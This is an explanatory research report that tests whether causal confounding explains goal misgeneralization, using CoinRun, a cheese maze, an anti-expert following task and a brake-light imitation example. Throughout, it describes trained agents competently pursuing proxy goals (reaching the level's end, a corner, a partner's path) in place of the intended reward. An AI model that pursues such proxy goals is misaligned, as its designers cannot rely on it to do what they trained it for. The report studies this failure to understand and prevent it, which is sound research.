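# Goal misgeneralization as confounding: what causal graphs explain about proxy goals, and where they fail

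## Proxy goals, causal graphs and the confounding model

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays capable in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. In the best-known case, an agent was trained on a video game in which the coin that earned the reward was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

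One explanation of such cases comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from correlations. The coin and the end of the level appeared together in training because a third factor, the program that built the levels, put them together, and the network came to rely on the wrong one. This report calls this explanation the confounding model. It is appealing because statisticians already know a good deal about such correlations and how to break them. It is also a more specific hypothesis than it sounds, and the published statements of it are only a sentence or two long.

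### Ascribing a goal to a policy

The standard definition of goal misgeneralization comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm adjusts the program so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities of actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) considers a policy trained on a reward function R and then placed in an environment that differs from the training one. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward R′. The paper calls R the intended objective and R′ the behavioral objective. R′ is the proxy goal, and pursuing it also earned high reward in training.

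An agent that gets stuck in a corner or twitches at random also earns little reward, but it has lost its capability rather than learned the wrong goal. The definition therefore depends on whether a policy "appears" to optimise something, which leaves open who makes that judgment.

Langosco and colleagues use an observer who compares hypotheses about a system, an idea they take from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* formalises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically, by its physical workings, and explaining it as if it acted on beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting"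 are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, part of a program that plays the board game Go, is better explained by beliefs and desires, even when it runs without search. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

To calculate this, the observer compares two weighted averages, the agent mixture and the device mixture. For the agent mixture, the observer lists candidate goals, gives each a prior weight, and averages how probable the recorded behaviour would be if a roughly rational planner were pursuing each goal. The device mixture is calculated the same way from a list of plain input-output rules that mention no goal. Whichever mixture gives the recorded behaviour the higher probability is the better description, and Bayes' rule converts the comparison into a probability that the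 system is an agent. Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment together with behaviour that the agent mixture, on average, explains better than the device mixture does. The same calculation also gives a probability for each goal on the list, and the "behavioral objective" is just this set of probabilities.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid of squares, where the list of possible goals contained every square the agent could reach. One policy reliably walked to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved, and its probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and its probability of being an agent was about 0.07. So the definition separates the two failures, at least when someone can list every candidate goal.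 They admit that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation becomes intractable in large environments. For their video games, they watched the agent and proposed a plausible goal, and they acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues give a broader definition that covers any learning system. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would make it pursue that goal well. They say the system need not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

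Under both definitions, an agent has a proxy goal if its behaviour fits one. But the confounding model is about what produced the behaviour, so it needs evidence that neither definition requires.

### Seeing shorts and putting them on

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether a window breaks or how much a person earns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether a cause counts as direct depends on which other variables the graph includes. Adding an intermediate step between a cause and its effect replaces the arrow between them with two arrows.

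Suppose that on sunny days a man tends to wear shorts, that on sunny days he also tends to buy ice cream, and that his choice of trousers has no effect on his appetite. The graph has three variables and two arrows:

shorts ← sunshine → ice cream

In an invented sample of 100 days, half are sunny. He wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy days. He buys ice cream on 60% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy days, regardless of what he is wearing.

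| | Days | Days with ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, shorts | 40 | 24 |
| Sunny, no shorts | 10 | 6 |
| Cloudy, shorts | 10 | 1 |
| Cloudy, no shorts | 40 | 4 |

Somebody who sees only the clothes and the purchases will find that the man was much more likely to buy ice cream when he wore shorts. He wore shorts on 50 days and bought ice cream on 25 of them, so P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.50. On the 50 days without shorts he bought it 10 times, so P(ice cream | no shorts) = 0.20.

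An ice cream seller might therefore hand out free shorts. To predict the result, he needs a different quantity, P(ice cream | do(shorts)). The do-operator stands for an intervention, in which somebody sets the variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the graph, this removes the arrow from sunshine to shorts. The man now wears shorts on all 100 days, 50 of which are still sunny. He buys ice cream on 30 of the sunny days and 5 of the cloudy ones, so P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.35. If the seller confiscated the man's shorts instead, the probability would also be 0.35. The difference of 30 percentage points disappears because sunshine caused all of it.

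Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, calls the first kind of question "seeing" and the second "doing", and argues that no amount of passively collected data can answer the second kind by itself. One has to add assumptions, in the form of a graph. Given a graph in which a third variable Z affects both X and Y, the answer is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z).

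The formula takes how often Y occurs when X does, at each value of Z, and averages these rates by how common each value of Z is in general, rather than how common it is when X occurs. For the shorts this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.35 again.

The formula uses the frequency of ice cream on cloudy days with shorts, and the table has ten such days. If the man wore shorts on every sunny day and never otherwise, there would be none, and we couldn't estimate that term from the data. To tell the effects of two variables apart, we need data in which they take different combinations of values, a condition statisticians call overlap. A game in which the coin always lies at the end of the level lacks this overlap between coin and end.

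Sunshine is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate beyond any effect of one on the other. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) found no agreed formal definition of the term in the literature and compared six candidates. The traditional definition, roughly a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, fails because adjusting for such a variable can introduce bias where there was none. The literature does clearly define confounding, which always concerns a particular effect of an exposure on an outcome. The claim "the proxy is confounded with the goal" is therefore incomplete, because it names two variables but not the effect that a person or training process is getting wrong.

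### From causal confusion to goals

Machine-learning researchers use "causal confusion" to describe a trained model that is wrong about what causes what in its environment, such as one that treats shorts as a way to produce ice cream. Some alignment researchers have extended the idea to goals. They argue that a model that is causally confused about objects related to its goals might competently pursue changes in the world that do not bring the reward it was trained to get.

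The argument developed around large networks that learn to predict from a fixed body of data, and its proponents also doubt that more diverse data would solve the problem. Such a network only observes, so the correlations it learns can differ from the effects of interventions. The standard examples of goal misgeneralization involve agents that act throughout their training, and Pearl himself lists acting on the world as one way to learn the effects of interventions. Applying the argument to these agents therefore needs a justification. The best one available is that an agent can set only its own actions. It can run to the end of the level as often as it likes, but it cannot move the coin, and only moving the coin would show whether the reward came from getting the coin or from reaching the end of the level.

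Langosco and colleagues come close to the same idea in their discussion of related work. They suggest that methods for finding predictors that stay valid across diverse environments might help a model "learn the true cause of the reward it receives". The phrase "true cause" presumably implies that the agent has instead learned something that was only correlated with that cause.

Neither statement comes with a causal graph, but both seem to need one with four variables: the intended goal G, the proxy P, the reward, and a common cause C, such as a level generator.

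P ← C → G → reward

In this graph the proxy P predicts reward because C links it to G, which causes the reward. Setting G by intervention changes the reward, but setting P does not. Training gets the effect of P on reward wrong. The graph also shows why the definition of a confounder matters. Adjusting for either C or G alone removes the bias. One of the six candidate definitions requires a confounder to belong to every minimal set of variables that removes the bias, so under that definition the graph contains confounding but no confounder. The definition that VanderWeele and Shpitser prefer requires membership in at least one such set, which makes the intended goal G a confounder. Reserving the word for the common cause C avoids both results.

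Confounding is much easier to check in a video game than in epidemiology. Pearl notes that the simple three-variable graph, with Z affecting X and Y and X affecting Y, has no testable implications, so an analyst who assumes it must take it on trust. In a video game, anyone can read the code that places the coin, or change it and run the experiment.

### Underspecification, the cheaper explanation

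A few lines before the remark about true causes, Langosco and colleagues explain the failure by underspecification rather than by causes. Underspecification means that many learned solutions fit the training data equally well but differ on new data. In their coin and maze games, they write, the training data do not determine how states map to reward, so misgeneralization is unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases do not match what the designers wanted. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture and training method favours one of several solutions that fit equally well. They expect it to favour proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that give the agent something to aim at more often. Shah and colleagues describe the same situation using two settings of a network's parameters that both score well in training but behave differently at test. Chance and inductive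 bias determine which one training finds.

Goal misgeneralization can be formalised without a causal graph. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a careful recent example, treats the true goal and the proxy goal as reward functions and classifies a game's levels by how these relate. A level fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level gives no signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. The definition does not specify why a level has this property, which could result from a common cause, a coincidence or a designer's oversight.

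Confounding and underspecification are different problems, and each can occur without the other. The table shows confounding without underspecification. With the weather hidden, the data fix P(ice cream | shorts) at 0.50, and more data would only confirm that number. A predictor that relies on shorts is the best one available, but it is still useless to the seller. Now suppose the weather is visible and the man wears shorts on all sunny days and no others. A predictor that uses the weather and one that uses the shorts fit the data equally well, so there is underspecification as well as confounding. Underspecification can also occur with no common cause, for instance when two descriptions fit every object in training because each object had both properties.

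The coin game looks more like the second situation than the first, since the coin is visible on the screen. The confounding model is therefore useful here only if it adds something to underspecification, which already predicts that an agent may go wrong when training doesn't distinguish between two goals. The confounding model adds an explanation of why training didn't distinguish them. It also predicts that breaking the link from the common cause to the proxy, while leaving the rest of the environment unchanged, will stop the proxy from predicting reward.

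### Four claims

Stated so that a case could count against it, the model comes to four claims. The division is a reconstruction, like the graph.

1. The intended goal is a variable in the causal graph of the training environment. "The agent touches the coin" qualifies: it is true or false in each episode, and one can imagine somebody making it true while the rest of the game runs as usual. A reward function is only a rule for scoring steps, but adding up the scores over an episode turns it into a variable too. The claim is in trouble when what the designers wanted depends on situations that never arose in training, because then there may be no fact about the training environment for the variable to record.

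2. The proxy is another variable, tied to the intended goal by a common cause and not itself a cause of reward. This is the most specific of the four. Two variables can also correlate because one causes the other, as when the proxy is a step on the way to the goal, and in that case an agent that pursues the proxy has the causes right and the amounts wrong. They can correlate because of how the agent itself behaves, too, since the agent's policy determines which episodes there are to correlate over.

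3. The network relies on the proxy in a testable sense. The obvious test is an intervention: change the proxy, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can also intervene on the network's internal activity. A high score from the agent mixture does not establish this claim, because the score compares descriptions of behaviour from the outside, and a policy may look as if it sought one thing while its computations track several others.

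4. The correlation is a defect of the training data that deployment exposes. In statistics a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect an effect of one variable on the other, and by that standard shorts and ice cream are spuriously correlated even in a town where the pattern never fails. Machine-learning authors often mean something else by the word, for example that the correlation will not hold where people use the system. Langosco and colleagues put their own condition in relative terms: the proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training and come apart from it in the test environment. That describes a pair of environments, and it does not by itself say that the first of them is defective.

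The claims also call for different evidence. Reading the environment's code can settle much of the first two, if the designers can say what they wanted. The third requires experiments on a trained network. The fourth depends on the deployment distribution (the situations in which people will use the system and how often each occurs), which may still be unknown when training ends.

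## CoinRun: the coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It belongs to Procgen, a suite of games whose designers had a program generate the levels so that agents would have to generalise instead of memorising a handful of them. Langosco and colleagues still found goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

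The only reward in CoinRun is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. The agent is a neural network that takes in the pixels of the current frame and outputs action probabilities, with no memory of earlier frames. Langosco and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This algorithm lets the policy play for a while, compares the reward that followed each action with the reward expected, and makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, limiting how much the policy changes at each step. The expectation comes from the value function, or "critic", another part of the same network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

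The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place without training the agent further, and the agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues modified the game themselves and got the same result.

An agent that ignored the coin would still bump into it now and then, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would have run into an invisible coin as a baseline. The trained agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicts. So the coin had some influence on its behaviour, even though running to the end would have earned every reward in training.

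### A graph of the game

Neither group drew a causal graph of CoinRun. The one below is a reconstruction from the rules of the game.

The causal graph starts with the level generator, which produces a layout that sets the positions of the wall and the coin. The agent sees part of the level on the screen and chooses its actions based on what it sees, with some randomness. Its actions move it through the level. If it reaches the coin's position, it touches the coin and receives the reward.

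- layout → wall position
- layout → coin position
- screen → actions → agent's position
- agent's position → contact ← coin position
- contact → reward

The list leaves out some arrows that matter little here. For example, the layout also affects the agent's position, since pits and enemies can stop it, and both the layout and the position affect what appears on the screen.

If the proxy is the wall, the confounding model fits this graph well. In training, a wall just ahead is an excellent sign that reward is near. But the wall contributes nothing to the reward. The two go together because of the path

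wall position ← layout → coin position → contact → reward,

which has the same shape as the four-variable graph of the confounding model, with one more step in it. Suppose somebody slides the wall ten squares to the right after the generator has finished and leaves the coin alone. An agent standing at the wall now gets nothing. If they move the coin instead, the reward moves with it. Nobody needs to run this experiment to know how it would come out, because the rules pay for the coin and for nothing else.

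Moving the wall to the left of the coin would affect the reward, because the wall would block the way and make the coin unreachable. Whether the wall and the coin have a common cause depends on how the generator works. If it sets the length of the level and places both objects accordingly, the layout is a common cause. If it builds the wall first and then places the coin beside it, the wall is itself a cause of the coin's position, and an intervention on the wall before the coin is placed would move the coin too. Anyone with the code can check which is true, but in both cases moving the wall in a finished level brings no reward.

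### The agent's own actions

The first problem is the choice of the wall as the proxy. Researchers usually say that the agent learned to go to the end of the level or to move right. These are actions, whereas the wall is something the agent sees. Confounding concerns a particular effect, so a conclusion about the effect of the wall may not hold for the effect of moving right.

Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent's actions are not confounded when it learns from its own play. Their example of confounding is a footballer who shoots only when she is healthy and close to the goal. A shot from close range goes in if she is healthy and the goalkeeper is unwell, and each of them is healthy half of the time. A coach who watches the matches without knowing who is injured will see half of her close-range shots go in. He would be wrong to conclude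 that ordering her to shoot from there gives an even chance of a goal. She is always healthy when she chooses to shoot, but only half of the time when he orders it, so the true chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Her health confounds his estimate because it affects both whether she shoots and whether she scores, and he can't observe it.

The player herself can't make this mistake. She knows whether she is healthy, and given that she is healthy and close, her chance of scoring is 1/2 whether the shot was her own idea or someone else's. Schulte and Poupart prove the general version. If the observations O include every direct cause of an action A, then for any outcome Y,

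P(Y | O, do(A)) = P(Y | O, A).

This is because an intervention on A only cuts the arrows into A. Once the variables those arrows come from are known, cutting the arrows makes no difference to anything else.

CoinRun clearly meets the condition. The agent's action depends only on the frame and a random draw, and the learning algorithm has the frame. Any part of the level that is off the screen can affect the reward, but it can affect the action only through the frame, so it isn't a confounder either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that there is no unobserved confounding when an agent learns online, because the agent repeatedly intervenes in its environment. This conclusion requires no assumption about the environment's structure beyond the order of events in time.

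The same holds for whole runs. In the training levels in which the agent reaches the end, it gets the coin. Now imagine that someone picks the agent up at the start of a randomly chosen training level and sets it down at the end. It gets the coin there too. Leaving aside a freak jump over the coin,

P(reward | do(go to the end)) = P(reward | go to the end) = 1.

The layout affects both sides, since an agent reaches the end more often in easy levels. But this doesn't matter, because the reward at the end is just as large and as certain in easy levels as in hard ones.

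Going to the end therefore causes reward in the training environment, in the interventionist sense of "causes". The agent's position affects whether it touches the coin, and touching the coin brings the reward. This contradicts the confounding model's claim that the proxy does not itself cause reward. The correlation between going to the end and being rewarded also isn't spurious in the statistical sense, since all of it comes from this causal effect.

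The coin's position is an effect modifier, a variable that changes how strongly, or whether, one variable affects another. Going to the end of the level brings reward when the coin is there, but not when the coin is on a ledge halfway along. Because the coin was always at the end during training, nothing showed the agent that the effect depended on the coin's position.

### Coin and wall never come apart

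One can still apply the confounding model to the wall, since the layout is a confounder there. But even if the learning algorithm had a complete record of every layout and tried to adjust for it, as one can for the weather in the shorts example, it would lack overlap, because no two training layouts have the same coin position and different wall positions.

It helps to set out what the agent can experience at any moment of training.

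| | Touching the coin | Not touching the coin |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the level | Reward 10 | Never happens |
| Anywhere else | Never happens | Reward 0 |

Filling each empty cell with either 0 or 10 gives four possible reward rules: a reward for touching the coin, for reaching the end, for doing both at once, or for doing either. All four fit every step of training exactly. They differ on a level with the coin in the middle, where the "coin" and "either" rules reward a detour to get it and the other two don't.

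Statisticians would say that the effect is not identifiable. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the standard definition: a causal quantity is identifiable, given some assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of data also imply the same value for the quantity. A model of CoinRun in which the reward comes from touching the coin and one in which it comes from reaching the end of the level imply the same training data, but they disagree about whether the agent is rewarded for touching a coin somewhere else. The effect is therefore identifiable only if the learner starts with an assumption that rules out one of the models.

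This problem is underspecification, which differs from bias. The coach in the football example has a biased estimate. As he watches more matches, it converges on 1/2, when the true value is 1/4. He could correct it by finding out who was injured. More play in CoinRun produces no such wrong number, because the data contain no information about the empty cells.

Langosco and colleagues make a comparison that fits this better than confounding does. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert act and tries to infer the expert's reward function. Researchers in that field distinguish two ways this can fail. In the first, the program cannot tell apart reward functions that differ harmlessly, as when one is twice the other. In the second and more serious, which they call experimental unidentifiability, the expert's behaviour is optimal for two reward functions that would call for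 different behaviour in some unobserved situation. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization can arise in the same way, when the situations that would distinguish the two goals appear only at test. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper from the company Aligned AI and collaborators that proposes an agent to solve the problem, gives much the same diagnosis. It says that the training data lack the detail needed to identify the intended goal, and the system settles on the simplest goal compatible with them.

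None of these descriptions requires a common cause, but a designer who knows the common cause can tell where to look in the code to fill in the empty cells.

### What changes when the coin moves

If going to the end of the level caused reward in training, then the agent's experience was accurate and became misleading only at test, so something must have changed between the two. Causal inference has a well-developed theory of transport, which means applying a causal conclusion from one environment to another where some mechanisms differ.

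Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the problem with a medical trial. Researchers in Los Angeles randomise a treatment and measure its effect in each age group. They would like to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the answer is to take the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

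P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where z is age and the asterisk marks New York. To put invented numbers on it, let the treatment cure 80% of the young and 40% of the old. If half of Los Angeles is young, the cure rate there is 60%. If only a quarter of New York is young, the rate is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 50%.

The Los Angeles figure was never confounded, because the researchers randomised the treatment, which is the best protection against confounding. The 60% figure correctly estimates the causal effect in Los Angeles but not in New York. An agent that plays CoinRun millions of times is in much the same position as these researchers. Its own actions are its experiment, and the result is right for the levels it played but may not hold when it is moved to different ones.

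To keep track of what differs, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram. This is the ordinary causal graph plus an extra node, usually a square marked S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may not be the same in both places. As *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) restates the convention, a variable without such an arrow has the same generating mechanism in both. For CoinRun, one arrow is enough:

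S → coin position

The rest of the game stays the same in the test. The agent runs and jumps as before, the generator places the wall in the same way, and touching the coin still earns a reward of 10. The agent also remains as skilled as before, because everything it had learned about pits and enemies depended on these unchanged mechanisms.

With the coin's position in the role of age, the transport formula becomes

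P*(reward | do(go to the end)) = Σ_k P(reward | do(go to the end), coin at k) P*(coin at k).

Suppose the coin is at the end in 5% of test levels, directly in the agent's path in another 20%, and out of the way in the remaining 75%. Then going to the end earns the reward in 25% of test levels, down from 100% in training. These percentages are invented, but the invisible-coin baseline of Langosco and colleagues in effect estimates the actual rate, since it measures how often an agent on its way to the end would hit a coin it could not see.

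A designer who knows the rules can fill in the formula for any k, but the agent can't, because k took only one value in training. The researchers in Los Angeles had patients of every age and needed only to reweight them. The equivalent of CoinRun would be a trial in which every patient was exactly thirty years old. This is the lack of overlap again in another form, and it means the transport problem can't be solved from the training data alone.

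The theory also helps explain why it matters which mechanism changed. In a variation on their example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which has no effect on the treatment but correlates with age, and leave age unmeasured. The result from Los Angeles applies unchanged if New Yorkers differ in language skill only because they learn the language earlier in life, but it needs correcting if they differ because they are older. The recorded statistics could be identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

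An equivalent case in CoinRun would be a test in which the designers leave the coin where the generator put it and extend the level beyond it, so that the wall stands further on. This breaks the correlation between coin and wall as thoroughly as moving the coin does. But an agent that runs to the end will usually pick up the coin on its way, and observers would probably report that it generalised very well. The network and its training history are the same in both tests. Saying that "the correlation broke" doesn't distinguish the tests, but the selection diagram does, because the arrow from S goes to the wall when the level is extended and to the coin when the coin is moved.

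Someone has to know which mechanisms stay the same, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing either graph alone. Researchers who modified a video game themselves already have that knowledge, but it may not be available for a system that people will use in places nobody has thought of yet.

### The value function as a prediction

A defender of the confounding model has a good reply to the point about actions. PPO also trains a value function, which predicts future reward from a frame rather than choosing an action. The agent can't move walls or coins, so it can only observe these features, which is the situation where confounding arises.

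The prediction then influences behaviour. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the signal for adjusting an action is

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the step, V(s) and V(s′) are the predicted values of the frames before and after it, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 (0.999 in these experiments). Suppose V is high for frames that show the wall. Then any action that brings the wall into view makes V(s′) larger than V(s), and the algorithm makes that action more likely, although the agent hasn't touched a coin yet. A mistaken belief about what the wall is worth, if one can call it that, could pass into the policy by this route, and no confounding of the actions themselves would be necessary.

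Other work in reinforcement learning treats features of the scene in this way. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) attributes spurious correlations among the parts of the state an agent observes to unobserved confounders. Its method trains an agent against perturbations of the hidden factor. In its experiments, which use only low-dimensional states, these agents do better than the alternatives when the confounder's value differs between training and test. The idea that an agent can act freely and still face confounded observations is therefore credible, and it has led to a working method.

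The reply supports a narrower model, in which features of the scene are confounded and actions are not. Even this model fits CoinRun less well than it first appears to. The value function is trained to predict the reward that will follow a given frame under the current policy. In Pearl's terms, this is a question about seeing, so the wall is legitimate evidence. A value function that relies on the wall makes no error in training. It would be wrong only about what happens if someone moves the wall or the coin, which it is never trained to estimate.

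In CoinRun the coin is on the screen by the time the agent gets near it, so the network can use it. A hidden factor is therefore not quite the problem here either. Varying the layout, which is the common cause, would achieve nothing. Training used 100,000 different layouts, and the coin was next to the wall in every one because the rule for placing the coin in a layout never changed. That rule has to change, as it did when Langosco and colleagues placed some of the training coins at random.

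Langosco and colleagues tested whether the value function relies on the wall and found that the critic and the policy had learned different proxies. This is hard to explain if the policy inherits its goal from the critic.

### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues repeated the demonstration in another Procgen game, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is normally at a random spot. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested it with the cheese at random spots. The agent went to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

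A reconstructed graph has nearly the same form as the one for CoinRun, and the same analysis applies. The generator lays out the maze and places the cheese, the agent's actions determine the agent's position, and the positions of the agent and the cheese together determine contact and therefore reward. The agent chooses its moves from frames that the learning algorithm also has, so going to the corner is unconfounded and does cause reward in training. The cheese is in the corner in every training maze, so there is no overlap. The test changes only the rule for placing the cheese, so the single arrow from S points to the cheese's position.

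Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a similar maze, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. They measure the size of such a change between training and deployment by the rise, from α to β, in the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. In the maze of Langosco and colleagues, α is zero. β is high but less than 1, because the randomly placed cheese occasionally lands in the corner or on the only route to it, and an agent heading for the corner gets it anyway. These two numbers measure how much trouble a proxy can cause after the change, but the selection diagram is needed to show which part of the environment changed.

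The maze fits the confounding model less well than CoinRun does. One reason is that whether the graph contains a confounder depends on which of two equally reasonable descriptions of the cheese's position one chooses. If one describes where the cheese appears on the screen, and the mazes differ in size, then size affects the positions of both the corner and the cheese and can be their common cause, as the layout is in CoinRun. If one describes the cheese by its place in the maze, as anyone would to another person, its position is constant in training. A constant doesn't correlate with anything, so there is nothing for a common cause to explain.

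CoinRun also allows an intervention on the proxy. An experimenter can move the wall, leave the coin where it is, and see what the agent does. In the maze, the proxy is a corner, which the experimenter can't move without rebuilding the maze around the agent, so they can move only the cheese.

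## Following an expert: a proxy with a true common cause

In the maze, the cheese never moved during training, so its position could not correlate with anything. In an experiment with coloured spheres, the intended goal and the proxy vary together from one episode to the next because a hidden variable determines both.

### The expert and the anti-expert

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) set out to build an agent that learns from a companion's example. A player in a three-dimensional world earns points by visiting spheres in a particular cyclic order, which the game picks at random and doesn't reveal. The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, the player gains 1 point for the next sphere in the order, loses 1 for a wrong sphere, and gets nothing for going back to the sphere it just left. After a wrong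 sphere, the player carries on as if that sphere were the first. The reverse order also earns points, so with five spheres, 2 of the 24 possible orders are right, and a random guess succeeds one time in twelve.

During training, the agent shares the world with an expert bot that follows the correct order. The bot disappears and reappears at random, so the agent has to remember the order as well as copy it. The agent earns reward only for its own visits. Its network has a memory and receives the previous step's reward as an input. An additional training signal makes the network predict where the bot is, but the agent gets no reward for following it.

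The task is very hard without the bot. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents alone, the agents learned to avoid the spheres altogether. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse et al., 2020) reports that, in an earlier grid version of the game, learners waited while the expert tried out spheres and took the penalties, and followed it only once it had found the correct order.

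Shah and colleagues replaced the trained agent's expert partner with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. They used worlds with five spheres and obstacles, and ran each pairing of agent and partner with 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere and collected one penalty after another. It scored far worse than a random policy, which usually earns 0 or 1, as does doing nothing. In tests by Bhoopchand and colleagues, an expert bot in a flat world of the same size averaged about 23.5 points per episode. The agent still found its way around the obstacles, so it had kept its skills. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck.

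Bhoopchand and colleagues had already noticed that this agent, which nobody designed to fail, keeps following a bot that switches to a wrong order halfway through an episode. If the bot shows a wrong order and then disappears, the agent keeps repeating that order alone.

### A hidden order with two effects

Neither group drew a causal graph of the game. This one is a reconstruction from the rules:

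- correct order → partner's path
- partner's path → agent's visits
- agent's visits → reward ← correct order

The list leaves out an arrow from past rewards to later visits, which the network could in principle use.

Suppose the partner has just left the first of five spheres. Two of the other four are neighbours of that sphere in the correct order, and either would pay. The expert always goes to one of these two. If an experimenter took control of the partner and sent it to one of the four at random, the chance that its sphere pays would be only one half:

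P(sphere pays | partner goes there) = 1

P(sphere pays | do(partner goes there)) = 1/2

The partner has no influence on which spheres give reward. The correct order accounts for the whole difference, just as sunshine did for the difference between days with and without shorts.

This example fits the second claim of the confounding model (that a common cause ties the proxy to the intended goal) better than CoinRun does. In CoinRun, the coin was on the screen, and one fixed rule kept it beside the wall. Here the common cause varies and the agent can't see it, so it is sensible in training to rely on the partner, which is the best evidence available.

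Under the second claim, the proxy also does not itself cause reward. The confounding model is right about this for the partner's path but wrong for the act of following it. Changing the partner's path doesn't affect the reward if the agent's visits stay the same. But an agent forced to follow the expert would collect full reward in training, so following does cause reward there, as running to the end did in CoinRun. By Schulte and Poupart's argument, the hidden order doesn't confound that effect either.

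There is also good evidence for the third claim, that the network relies on the partner's path. The correct order earns reward in both directions, so Bhoopchand and colleagues could choose which direction the bot demonstrated without changing the reward rule. Over 1,000 trials, every correct circuit that the agent completed went in the bot's direction. This intervention on the proxy is much cleaner than any that is possible with a wall in CoinRun.

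### Four spheres are enough

In a selection diagram for the test, the arrow from S points to the partner's path, since only the rule that produces the path has changed. The anti-expert needs to know the correct order to get every step wrong. So the common cause is still there, and the partner's path still carries information about the correct order, although a naive follower draws the wrong conclusion from it.

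Shah and colleagues remark that the agent could in principle realise from its rewards that it was visiting the wrong spheres. A player who understood the rules and kept track of the rewards could also work out the correct order after four spheres, leave the anti-expert and make no more mistakes. Call the spheres A, B, C, D and E in the order in which the anti-expert visits them. Ignoring direction, there are twelve possible circuits. A follower earns a point at A and loses one at B, so A and B are not neighbours in the correct order, which leaves six circuits. A penalty at C leaves two. A penalty at D leaves only A, C, E, B, D, which takes every second sphere on the anti-expert's path.

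A network of this kind can learn to experiment. In the simplest version of the game, with four spheres in a small flat world, Bhoopchand and colleagues saw training go through four phases. The agent first explored, then followed the bot, and then also remembered the order when the bot was gone. In the last phase it tried out different orders, inferred the right one from the rewards, and carried it out more efficiently than the bot. The researchers deliberately kept their main agent out of this last phase by making the worlds harder as it improved, so that learning from the bot always earned more reward than working alone.

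The main agent therefore had little reason to learn to judge a partner by the penalties that followed from copying it, because it met only near-perfect experts in training. It presumably entered some wrong spheres, but a penalty almost always meant that it had strayed from the expert's order or forgotten it, and the remedy was to copy more carefully. "Copy the partner" and "copy the partner unless its order loses points" would have earned nearly the same reward. The training data thus leave the goal underspecified as well as confounded. As in CoinRun, this is due to a lack of overlap, since the data contain no partner that takes a wrong order.

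### The brake light

Researchers first formalized causal confusion in imitation learning, where a program learns from recordings of an expert. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw, then acts on its own predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns from images of the road and dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road the network trained with the dashboard covered drives well, while the other brakes only when the light is already on.

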